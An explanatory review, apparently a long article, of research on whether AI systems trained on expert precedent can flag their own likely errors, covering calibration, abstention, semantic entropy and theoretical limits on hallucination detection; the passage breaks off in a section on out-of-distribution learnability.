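# Can AI systems trained on past cases tell when they are wrong about new ones?

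## What it means for a system to know that it is wrong

Many AI systems learn from records of expert work, such as court rulings and diagnoses, along with the reasoning that judges and doctors gave for them. These systems do well on cases that resemble the records, but they can give fluent, wrong answers to novel cases, which differ from past ones in a way that affects the right answer. People who rely on such a system would like it to flag when its answer may be wrong or when a case is unlike those it was trained on.

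In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the case of a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a racing heart and low blood oxygen. He had had a collapsed lung before, and so had someone in his family. The model correctly diagnosed another collapsed lung. The researchers then changed one line of the history, replacing the patient's own earlier collapsed lung with a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs. This made pulmonary embolism the right diagnosis, but the model answered "collapsed lung" again.

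Chen and colleagues built 5,383 such pairs across 49 diseases. Among pairs whose original version the model had diagnosed correctly, GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis on 52% of the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 43%. These results illustrate a way models fail, but the rates do not carry over to an ordinary clinic, because the pairs are deliberately close calls and newer ones have since replaced all three models tested.

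One way to build a precedent-trained system is to store the cases and compare each new one with them. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, did this with German statutes. Their program turned each question into a list of numbers, found the six stored passages whose numbers were closest, and gave the full provisions to a language model. A system with a store can at least report how far a new case is from the closest stored item. The alternative is to train a neural network on the expert text, so that the cases remain only as adjustments to its internal weights. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes one example, a multilingual language model further trained on 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions. Such a network has no stored cases to compare with a new one, so any sign that the new case is unfamiliar has to come from the network's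 own computations. General-purpose language models are networks of this kind, though many products now add a document store or a web search.

A store of past cases would not by itself prevent a wrong diagnosis for the man with chest pain. His altered history differs from the original in only one line, so the nearest stored case is quite likely to be one of a collapsed lung.

### Three separate tasks

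"Knowing that it is wrong" can mean noticing that a case is unfamiliar, estimating the chance that an answer is wrong, or finding the particular mistake. People often treat these as one ability, partly because one number can seem to measure several of them. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the probability a classifier gives its top choice to detect both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. Both tended to get lower top probabilities than correct answers, and the method became a standard baseline.

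Whether an input is unfamiliar is a different question from whether the system is likely to be wrong about it, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated with image classifiers. A photograph that contains several objects is familiar to a classifier trained on such photographs, yet the classifier has good reason to be uncertain about which object to name. Measures of uncertainty separated these ambiguous but familiar images from images of new categories only slightly better than chance. Classifiers were also often confident about unfamiliar images. They were as confident about pictures of striped textures, a category absent from the training set, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 classifiers, an alarm set to stay silent for 95% of familiar images also stayed silent, on average, for more than 60% of the images from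 new categories. An unfamiliar input also need not produce an error. For example, a program that learned from handwritten digits may read printed ones correctly.

Finding a specific mistake is also different from estimating the chance of one. A system may assign a 40% chance of error to a ten-step argument without identifying which step fails, or catch an arithmetic slip in a routine damages claim without any estimate of its overall reliability. A response can also contain mistakes even when its conclusion is right. Prior and colleagues put 115 questions to ChatGPT-5.1 about German provisions that changed after its training data ended. It reached the right conclusion on 40% of them, helped by the fact that many legal questions have only two possible answers, but no response earned full marks for its legal reasoning. Even a perfect estimate of whether each conclusion was right would not have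 identified the faults in the reasoning.

Whether a reader can catch a model's mistake also depends on what its written reasoning includes. In more than a third of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive evidence, so a reader would have to go back to the patient's history to catch the mistake. In others, the reasoning mentioned the evidence only briefly or explained it away, and a careful reader could catch the mistake from the reasoning itself.

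### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Most research on flags concerns the chance of error, and it relies on two properties of a model's confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20 wrong answers.

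The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows three invented models that each get 80 out of 100 answers right but distribute their confidence differently.

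| Confidence reported | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score | Error rate on the 40 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.50 | 0.160 | 20% (ties broken at random) |
| 60% on the right answers, 50% on the wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 0.178 | 0% |
| 95% on 40 answers (38 right), 70% on 60 answers (42 right) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.145 | 5% |

The combination in the middle row, perfect ranking with badly placed numbers, occurs in practice. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease on 61 patients. All five ranked every sick patient above every healthy one. Yet one model identified only 39% of the healthy patients as healthy, because its probabilities were so high that most healthy patients crossed the threshold for a positive result.

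The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. But the score combines calibration and discrimination, and in the table the model with no discrimination scores better than the one that ranks perfectly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore warns against crediting a better Brier score to calibration alone. The warning applies to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 frontier models for a percentage with each answer to 200 four-option questions and treated the Brier score as a measure of calibration. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score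 for guessing at random and reporting 25% every time, so their percentages were a poor guide to how much weight to give their answers, whatever the mix of causes.

A system can abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to someone else. The idea goes back to 1970, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) sets out two quantities that describe the result: coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. The last model in the table has a 20% error rate if it answers everything. If it answers only where it reports 95% confidence, the error rate drops to 5% and coverage to 40%, and the system withholds 42 right answers along with 18 wrong ones.

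How many questions a model must decline to reach a given error rate depends on how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A developer can recalibrate the model by mapping its scores onto better ones, but if the mapping keeps their order, this trade-off stays the same. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared models' rankings on exam questions in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. Averaged over seven models, AUROC, which measures the quality of the ranking, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Accuracy was also lower in those languages, and Grimbly could not separate the effect of weaker confidence signals from that of the questions being harder for the models.

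A model's overall accuracy also limits what even a perfect ranking of its answers can achieve. If a model gets 4 questions in 100 right and has to answer 10 of them, at most 4 of those 10 answers can be right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports an example from rare-disease diagnosis. Qwen-32B ranked its own diagnoses very well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but so few were right that its accuracy at 10% coverage could not exceed 43%. How useful a flag is therefore depends on how often the system is wrong.

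### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from that distribution. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D can serve directly as answer probabilities. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. That share measures output consistency, meaning how strongly the possible answers concentrate on one answer, right or wrong. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence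 as a percentage, but the model generates that percentage as text, and it may not match either of the other figures.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the less probability it gave to the actual next token, the larger its penalty. This favours calibration. Suppose a model puts 70% on its leading answer over some set of questions and is right on 60% of them. Moving some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining is unlikely to leave such an easily fixed error in place. Their argument applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers will be distributed. They proved parts of this account and tested its predictions on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence,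 but not when they reasoned step by step before answering.

In later training, people or automatic checks score whole responses, and developers adjust the model towards responses that score well, which need not reward an accurate probability. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning of this kind systematically broke the calibration that pretraining had produced. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies with the same result. Asking the model for a percentage can partly compensate, since some studies found the stated figure better calibrated than the token probabilities, though it tends to be too high. The conversational format also distorts confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models trained this way are markedly more confident in an answer that appears as their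 own output than in the same answer from a user.

### Kinds of novelty, and the traces they leave

Calibration is always relative to a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on one set but not another. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now receives. A case from the new source is called out-of-distribution. Shifts differ in how they affect the right answer and in whether they can be detected from the input.

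The mildest kind of change is familiar content in a new form, such as a scan from another hospital's machine or Grimbly's translated exam questions. The change is easy to detect, because a question in Swahili looks different from one in English. But the right answer is the same, so this is not a novel case in the strict sense, and a system that flagged every Swahili question would raise many false alarms, meaning flags on correct answers.

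A new category is worse, because every answer the system can give is wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The picture contains ample evidence that it shows neither animal, but the classifier's output may not reflect that evidence, because training only required it to extract what separates cats from dogs. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A method that measured how far each image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation picked out the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

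When a case combines known features in a new way, like the young man's chest pain and clot, each feature is familiar and only the combination can show that the case is new. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions that pair a familiar cue with a fact that makes it misleading. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which normally raise concern about bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66% on the set, and the best model scored 52%. Kim and colleagues also put each question to the models 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. The models' answers agreed across the repeats more than their accuracy justified, so wrong answers were often consistent enough to look certain. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the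 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

A changed rule is the hardest kind of change to see, because old answers become wrong while the cases look the same. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to the termination of a lease had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. In one of the questions from Prior and colleagues, a tenant sends such an email on February 20, 2025. The date is the only sign that the new rule applies, and it helps only a system that has the amendment. The prompt gave the models a fixed sentence to return when information was insufficient. Over the 115 questions of this type, ChatGPT-5.1 never used it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times. When given a database of statutes filtered by date, both models reached the right conclusion on 83% to 87% of the questions.

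A system can have both the date of a case and the relevant rule and still apply the wrong law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which provisions governed, in the older statutes or in the Civil Code that replaced them in 2021. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the court's own citations, every model scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the older law did. Yet when shown a single provision and asked which version of the law it came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They had the information but didn't use it, so a better method might reduce these errors. But if a rule changes after training and the case file carries no sign of the change, no system can find the right answer from the input alone, because two identical inputs can have different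 right answers. The more pessimistic arguments about learning from precedent start from this problem.

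## The view that models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

Any system can miss a rule change that leaves no sign in the case file. But many errors occur simply because the model lacks the knowledge a question requires. Researchers who are optimistic about flagging likely errors argue that this lack shows in the probabilities the model computes. If the model learned a fact in training, it gives one answer most of the probability. If it didn't, it spreads the probability over several answers and tends to give a low figure when asked whether its answer is right. On this view, an ordinary language model already contains the information needed to flag likely errors, and developers mainly need good ways to read that information and put it on a sensible scale.

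### Asking a model to rate its own answer

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. These models are far less capable than today's, but researchers still use the methods.

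The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. Kadavath and colleagues used this format to get a confidence figure for open questions too. The model first answers the question. They then give it a new prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True).

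Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short programs and passages with a missing word. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The gap in accuracy between answers rated above 50% and all answers grew with model size. They inferred that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. If that continues, larger models should both make fewer errors and be relatively better at detecting the ones they make.

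Without worked examples from the same task in the prompt, however, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated. Twenty examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved the separation less. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models. A model's own mistakes are hard for it to catch because it already rates the answers it has just produced as plausible.

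Showing the model several of its own attempts at a question helped it judge whether a given answer was right. In one example, the model had to judge whether "James Monroe" was the right answer to who the third president of the United States was. The prompt included five sampled answers, in which Thomas Jefferson appeared twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Lists like this clearly improved P(True) on tasks with short answers, but helped less with programs and worked maths solutions, where attempts are harder to compare.

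### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". To create the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them. If 20 were right, the target for that question was two thirds. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

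P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. P(IK) also depended partly on what the particular model knew, not only on how hard a question is for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Each gave higher scores to questions that only it could answer than to those only the other could. The difference was just five to seven percentage points, so most of the score may still reflect general difficulty.

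P(IK) did worse on new kinds of task. After training on trivia alone, the largest model still ranked arithmetic questions very well (0.93) but was not far above chance on passages with a missing word (0.61). Kadavath and colleagues reported as a main finding that P(IK) was often poorly calibrated on new tasks. Most of the scores were too low, which would lead to false alarms more often than misses. But when they trained on four other tasks and tested on school maths, the scores were too high, so a developer could not have known in advance whether to raise or lower the scores on a new task.

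Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study shapes. They told it to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Some turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts for these averaged 62%, but it solved 9 of them, or 10%.

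The forecasts were useless as probabilities, but they still carried information about which problems the model could solve. Their AUROC was 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. This is valuable evidence for the optimistic view because the model could not have looked up or remembered the answers. But the evidence is limited. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and they were not all independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. A mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to judge whether an attempt is likely to succeed.

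These forecasts seem to be improving. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their confidence before they attempted a task. Overconfidence fell with each successive Claude model tested. Several models, though not all, also became less overconfident after seeing a record of their earlier successes and failures, which helped them make better decisions about which tasks to take on. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were no better than other models at predicting their success on tasks with many steps.

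### Measuring agreement between answers

A program can sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Kadavath and colleagues tested the idea that invented answers vary more than remembered ones by drawing 200 answers per question. The answers varied more, on average, when the model was wrong. On programming tasks, however, this signal got weaker as models grew, because a capable model can write many different programs that are all correct.

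Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. They used this to detect errors they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could produce a different one. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

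The method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question, letting chance decide among the likely tokens each time.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. In the simplest version, each group's probability *p* is its share of the samples, and the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the groups.

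If eight of ten answers mean the same thing and the other two differ from them and from each other, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first group contributes 0.18 and the others 0.23 each, for an entropy of about 0.64 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings, and zero if they all had the same meaning, even if they were all wrong. When the entropy is high, the system can abstain or search for documents.

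Supporters expect semantic entropy to work on new cases because it uses only the model's answers to the question at hand and needs no training on labelled mistakes. A detector trained that way depends on future mistakes resembling past ones. If a question is unfamiliar and the model has no well-supported answer, several answers should be about equally plausible, so repeated sampling should produce different ones. That variation would warn of a likely error even if nobody had foreseen that type of case.

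Farquhar and colleagues tested this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True). A classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.69, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that models are better at this than Kadavath and colleagues had thought: "they just don't know they know what they don't know". In other words, the spread of a model's answers contains information that asking the model directly does not reveal.

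Pretrained models further support the argument. Nakkiran and colleagues found that they were calibrated even at a billion parameters or fewer, so this kind of self-knowledge does not seem to require a very capable model.

These results show that semantic entropy needs no labelled examples from a new subject. They are weaker evidence that it works on novel cases, because a trivia or biology question can be new to the detector but of a kind that appeared many times in the model's training data. The datasets were not built to test whether answers also vary in meaning when a case departs from precedent in one important respect.

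The method can also be applied to longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, split them into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and measured how well these agreed with the claim. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each was likely to be true. In a legal opinion or a medical report, flagging one claim is much more useful than flagging the whole document. The method can also raise false alarms by grouping answers wrongly. When some answers gave a television service's launch as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the program counted these as two different meanings.

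### Results from newer models

Generating ten samples per question takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) described a check they developed at Amazon that takes less. After the model has answered, the program adds the prompt "Is this answer correct?" and reads the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The confidence score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two. If "Yes" gets 0.6, "No" gets 0.2 and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.75. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, Xie and colleagues applied the same division to the probabilities of the labels.

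Across seven tasks, five open models had average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 without extra training. Their calibration was weaker, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 to 26 percentage points. Xie and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate correct outputs, including correct judgments of its own answers. Its AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 16 points to 3.

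They attribute the original miscalibration to reinforcement learning, which keeps moving probability towards the response with the highest reward even when its advantage is slight. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning and they did not observe it causing the miscalibration. Imitation repaired the calibration, while a further round of reinforcement learning on the same data left the AUROC unchanged and narrowed the gap only a little, to 13.5 points.

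Better calibration made the score easier to use. In one test, the model looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Before calibration improved, its scores bunched near zero and one, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. Afterward, with a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have had from doing so for every question. But the training data covered all seven test tasks, and Xie and colleagues warn that the scores may be unreliable on questions unlike those in the training data.

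For large commercial models, the best evidence comes from the probabilities they state. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that no model could answer from its training data, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026. The better models typically reported 25%, which is correct for a blind guess among four options. Over the whole test, a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about level with the two best models. Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 scored better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. Some of that improvement may come from greater accuracy rather than better calibration. The kiosk question is also an easy test, because it is obvious that a model would not know the answer.

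Calibration differs a good deal between companies' models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on questions in their plain form and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Models from six labs gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with confidence above 80% and 15 with confidence below 50%. A reviewer who checked only the answers below 50% would have caught 9% of the errors.

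The best way to ask for a model's confidence also depends on the model. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that Gemini's stated percentages separated its right answers from its wrong ones well on questions about tables, with an AUROC of 0.81. Switching to P(True) cut this to 0.51, about chance, although it helped other models. An organization therefore has to test a flag on the model it uses.

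### Which errors should raise a flag

If models can tell when they are likely to be wrong, their flags should catch errors that come from missing knowledge: obscure facts, half-learned details, and calculations that go wrong differently each time. They should also catch novel cases for which the training data suggests no clear answer. They should miss errors that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot detect misconceptions learned from training data or systematic failures of reasoning.

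Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how large this blind spot is. They drew 15 extra answers to each science or trivia question and separated the errors that all the samples repeated from those that varied. In tests on four models, semantic entropy detected the varying errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but the repeated errors with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers come with a few stray alternatives, so the method rates those correct answers as more likely to be wrong. P(True) fell less, from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

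Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in models of increasing size. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but errors repeated across samples stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but agreement between samples cannot reveal a larger share of them, so self-checking may not improve with scale.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) proposes token probabilities as a backup, since a model could repeat a wrong answer while giving its words a low probability. In Tan and colleagues' tests, however, token probabilities scored only 0.46 to 0.63 on repeated errors.

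Misconceptions are a clear example of the problem. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong, and models learn the popular wrong answers from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers on these questions with a score of only 0.58. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on such questions, because their account of why pretraining produces calibration applies only to questions typical of the training data. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not distinguish what is true from what people say.

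A shared bias can even make models more confident when they are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which text a teenager had written. Several treated writing style as evidence of the author's age. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher on the wrong answers. For some of these models, a human reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have been checking the ones more likely to be right.

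If the old cases favor no particular answer to a new one, a system trained on precedent should give varying answers, which are likely to be flagged. If they strongly favor an answer that no longer holds, as with the old German rule on tenants' objections, the system may well give that answer every time. The models that Kim and colleagues tested with misleading medical cues showed signs of this.

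## The view that past cases cannot show where they stop applying

A system can keep giving an old answer after the rule has changed even if its training records contain no mistakes. Under the German rule that applied until the end of 2024, a court was right to reject a tenant's objection sent by email. A system trained on many such rulings would learn the rule accurately, but it could not learn from them when the rule would end.

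The pessimistic view is that, in general, past cases cannot show where they stop applying. Any collection of correct past cases fits a rule that covers all future cases, but it also fits a rule that stops holding just beyond the last one. Adding more cases of the same kind or using a larger model does not settle which rule is right. If that is right, a system that learns only from correct cases has no basis for recognizing when they first stop applying.

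### A theorem about learning from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) made this argument precise in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They built on E. Mark Gold's 1967 framework for studying whether a learner could work out a language from example sentences alone. In their version, each candidate "language" is the set of all true statements in one possible world, and a hallucination is a statement outside the set for the actual world.

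The framework is a game between a detector and an imagined adversary:

1. The adversary chooses the true set, *K*, from a known list of candidates. It also chooses *G*, the set of statements that some model can produce.
2. The adversary shows the detector the members of *K* one at a time. It may choose the order and repeat members, but every member has to appear eventually.
3. After each example, the detector gives a verdict: "no errors" if it judges everything in *G* to be true, and "errors" otherwise. It can check whether any particular statement belongs to *G*.

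The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its verdicts are right, whatever the adversary chose. That point may come arbitrarily late, and the detector may use unlimited computing power. Even so, Karbasi and colleagues proved that a successful detector exists only for some lists of candidates. These are exactly the lists for which a learner could identify *K* from the same examples, that is, eventually settle on the right candidate.

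In one half of the proof, a detector that has identified *K* compares more and more of the model's statements with it and eventually finds any error. The other half starts from a successful detector and uses it to test each candidate set as if that set were a model's output. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears as an example. A candidate that is too broad never conflicts with an example, but the detector eventually finds that it contains errors. Eventually, the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the right one. The detector is therefore needed to expose rules that are too broad, such as a precedent applied beyond its proper range.

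Gold's own example shows how detection can fail. Let the candidates be every non-empty finite set of positive whole numbers, plus the set of all of them. Suppose the model can produce any number at all. If *K* is the set of all numbers, the right verdict is "no errors". If *K* is finite, the right verdict is "errors". Against any detector, the adversary can proceed like this:

1. Show the number 1 again and again until the verdict is "errors".
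2. Show the next new number, then the next, until the verdict is "no errors".
3. Repeat the latest number until the verdict is "errors", then go back to step 2.

The detector fails however the game goes. If the game gets stuck in step 1 or step 3, the examples come from a finite set, but the verdict stays at "no errors" forever. If it gets stuck in step 2, the examples run through all the numbers, but the verdict stays at "errors" forever. If it never gets stuck, the examples again run through all the numbers, but the verdict keeps switching forever. The adversary can also choose *K* before the game starts, because it can work out what a fixed procedure will do.

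The proof works because, after any number of examples, the set containing only those examples is still a candidate. This is not true if each candidate consists of the multiples of some number. A learner can then take the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. If *K* is the multiples of 6, this divisor reaches 6 by the time 6 itself appears, and never changes after that. A detector therefore exists for this class, although Karbasi and colleagues present it as a class with no detector.

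In 1980 Dana Angluin found the general condition, which is that each candidate must have a finite set of "tell-tale" examples that no narrower candidate contains in full. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough, since it rules out the multiples of 12, of 18 and so on. In Gold's class, no finite collection of examples is enough for the set of all numbers. In law or medicine, the question is whether any finite record could exclude every narrower version of a rule. A principle that has governed every contract so far might not govern a type of contract that nobody has made yet.

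The theorem concerns everything a model might produce, not a single statement. In this framework, a detector can always judge a single statement correctly in the end by flagging it until it appears among the true examples and then removing the flag. This method is useless because it raises a false alarm on every correct answer to a new case until someone else confirms the answer. A more practical detector might estimate whether a model's errors exceed some tolerable share, but Karbasi and colleagues leave that version as an open problem.

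Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a result that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2024. For any list of infinite candidate sets, a learner that receives only true examples can eventually produce new true statements without further error. For some lists, then, a system can stop making mistakes even though no detector trained on the same examples could reliably confirm it. But the system chooses what to produce, and in some cases the statements that the original method generates make up a vanishing share of all the true ones. A system used in a court or a hospital has to deal with the cases that arrive, so it cannot limit itself to questions it can answer without error.

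### What labelled mistakes add

Detection becomes possible if the examples include labelled mistakes. In a second version of the game, the adversary lists every statement, true and false, each with the correct label. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a successful detector then exists for every list of candidates. It only has to output "errors" if the model can produce any statement labelled false so far, and "no errors" otherwise. Detection is now easy for Gold's class, because a single number labelled false rules out the set of all numbers.

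Labelled mistakes therefore provide information that no number of correct examples can. But the guarantee is weak because it holds only eventually and over a list that covers every possible case. If a model's only mistake is the millionth statement on the list, the detector will give 999,999 wrong verdicts before it gives a right one. It catches the mistake only after someone else has identified it, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the first new case. A practical detector would try to generalize from labelled mistakes to similar ones, but the proof does not ensure that it would do so correctly. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many labelled mistakes a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

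Courts and hospitals do produce some labels showing that a past decision was wrong. When an appeal court reverses a ruling, it marks the ruling as wrong and usually explains why. A biopsy or an autopsy can reveal that a diagnosis was mistaken. But these labels cover only some mistakes. Many losing parties never appeal, and a patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to another doctor.

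Some of the labels are also ambiguous. An appeal court may reverse a ruling because of a procedural fault even though the outcome was right. When a legislature changes a statute, the older rulings were correct at the time, so labeling them "wrong" without a date would be misleading. Reversals and corrected diagnoses record the mistakes of judges and doctors, but a model may make mistakes that no professional would, and experts can label those only by reviewing the model's output. Karbasi and colleagues regard this as a reason why training on human feedback helps, since reviewers mark bad responses as well as good ones. Developers can also write unanswerable questions and label them as such.

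Even one false example among those presented as correct can prevent a learner from finding the exception to a rule. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a world in which every statement is true except one, and the learner has to find the exception. If all the examples are correct, the learner can keep guessing the first statement, in some fixed order, that has not yet appeared. Eventually that guess is right and stays right. If the examples may include one false statement, an adversary choosing them can list every statement, so the list is the same whichever one is the exception. In principle, a single bad ruling that nobody has reversed could hide the limit of a rule in the same way.

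The same work examines a weaker kind of record, which establishes only that one of two statements is true and the other false, as when one pathologist calls a tumour benign, another calls it malignant, and nobody finds out who was right. Such pairs help to find the single exception, because every valid pair must contain it and an invalid pair is easy to spot. They are useless when one candidate contains the first statement of every pair and another contains the second, because both candidates fit the pairs equally well. When the records contain no errors, a learner can identify fewer classes from unresolved disagreements than from correct examples, so a database of split opinions is a poor substitute for one that also records who was right.

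### When a program can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs

A detector could judge only whether a case comes from the same source as its training data, and abstain when it does not. This is a more modest aim than judging truth. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a program can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. Their classifier has to assign familiar inputs to the right categories and put everything else in an extra category, "other", of which it has seen no examples. They call the task learnable if there is one algorithm that, for every combination of familiar and new sources that might occur, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error as the training set grows.

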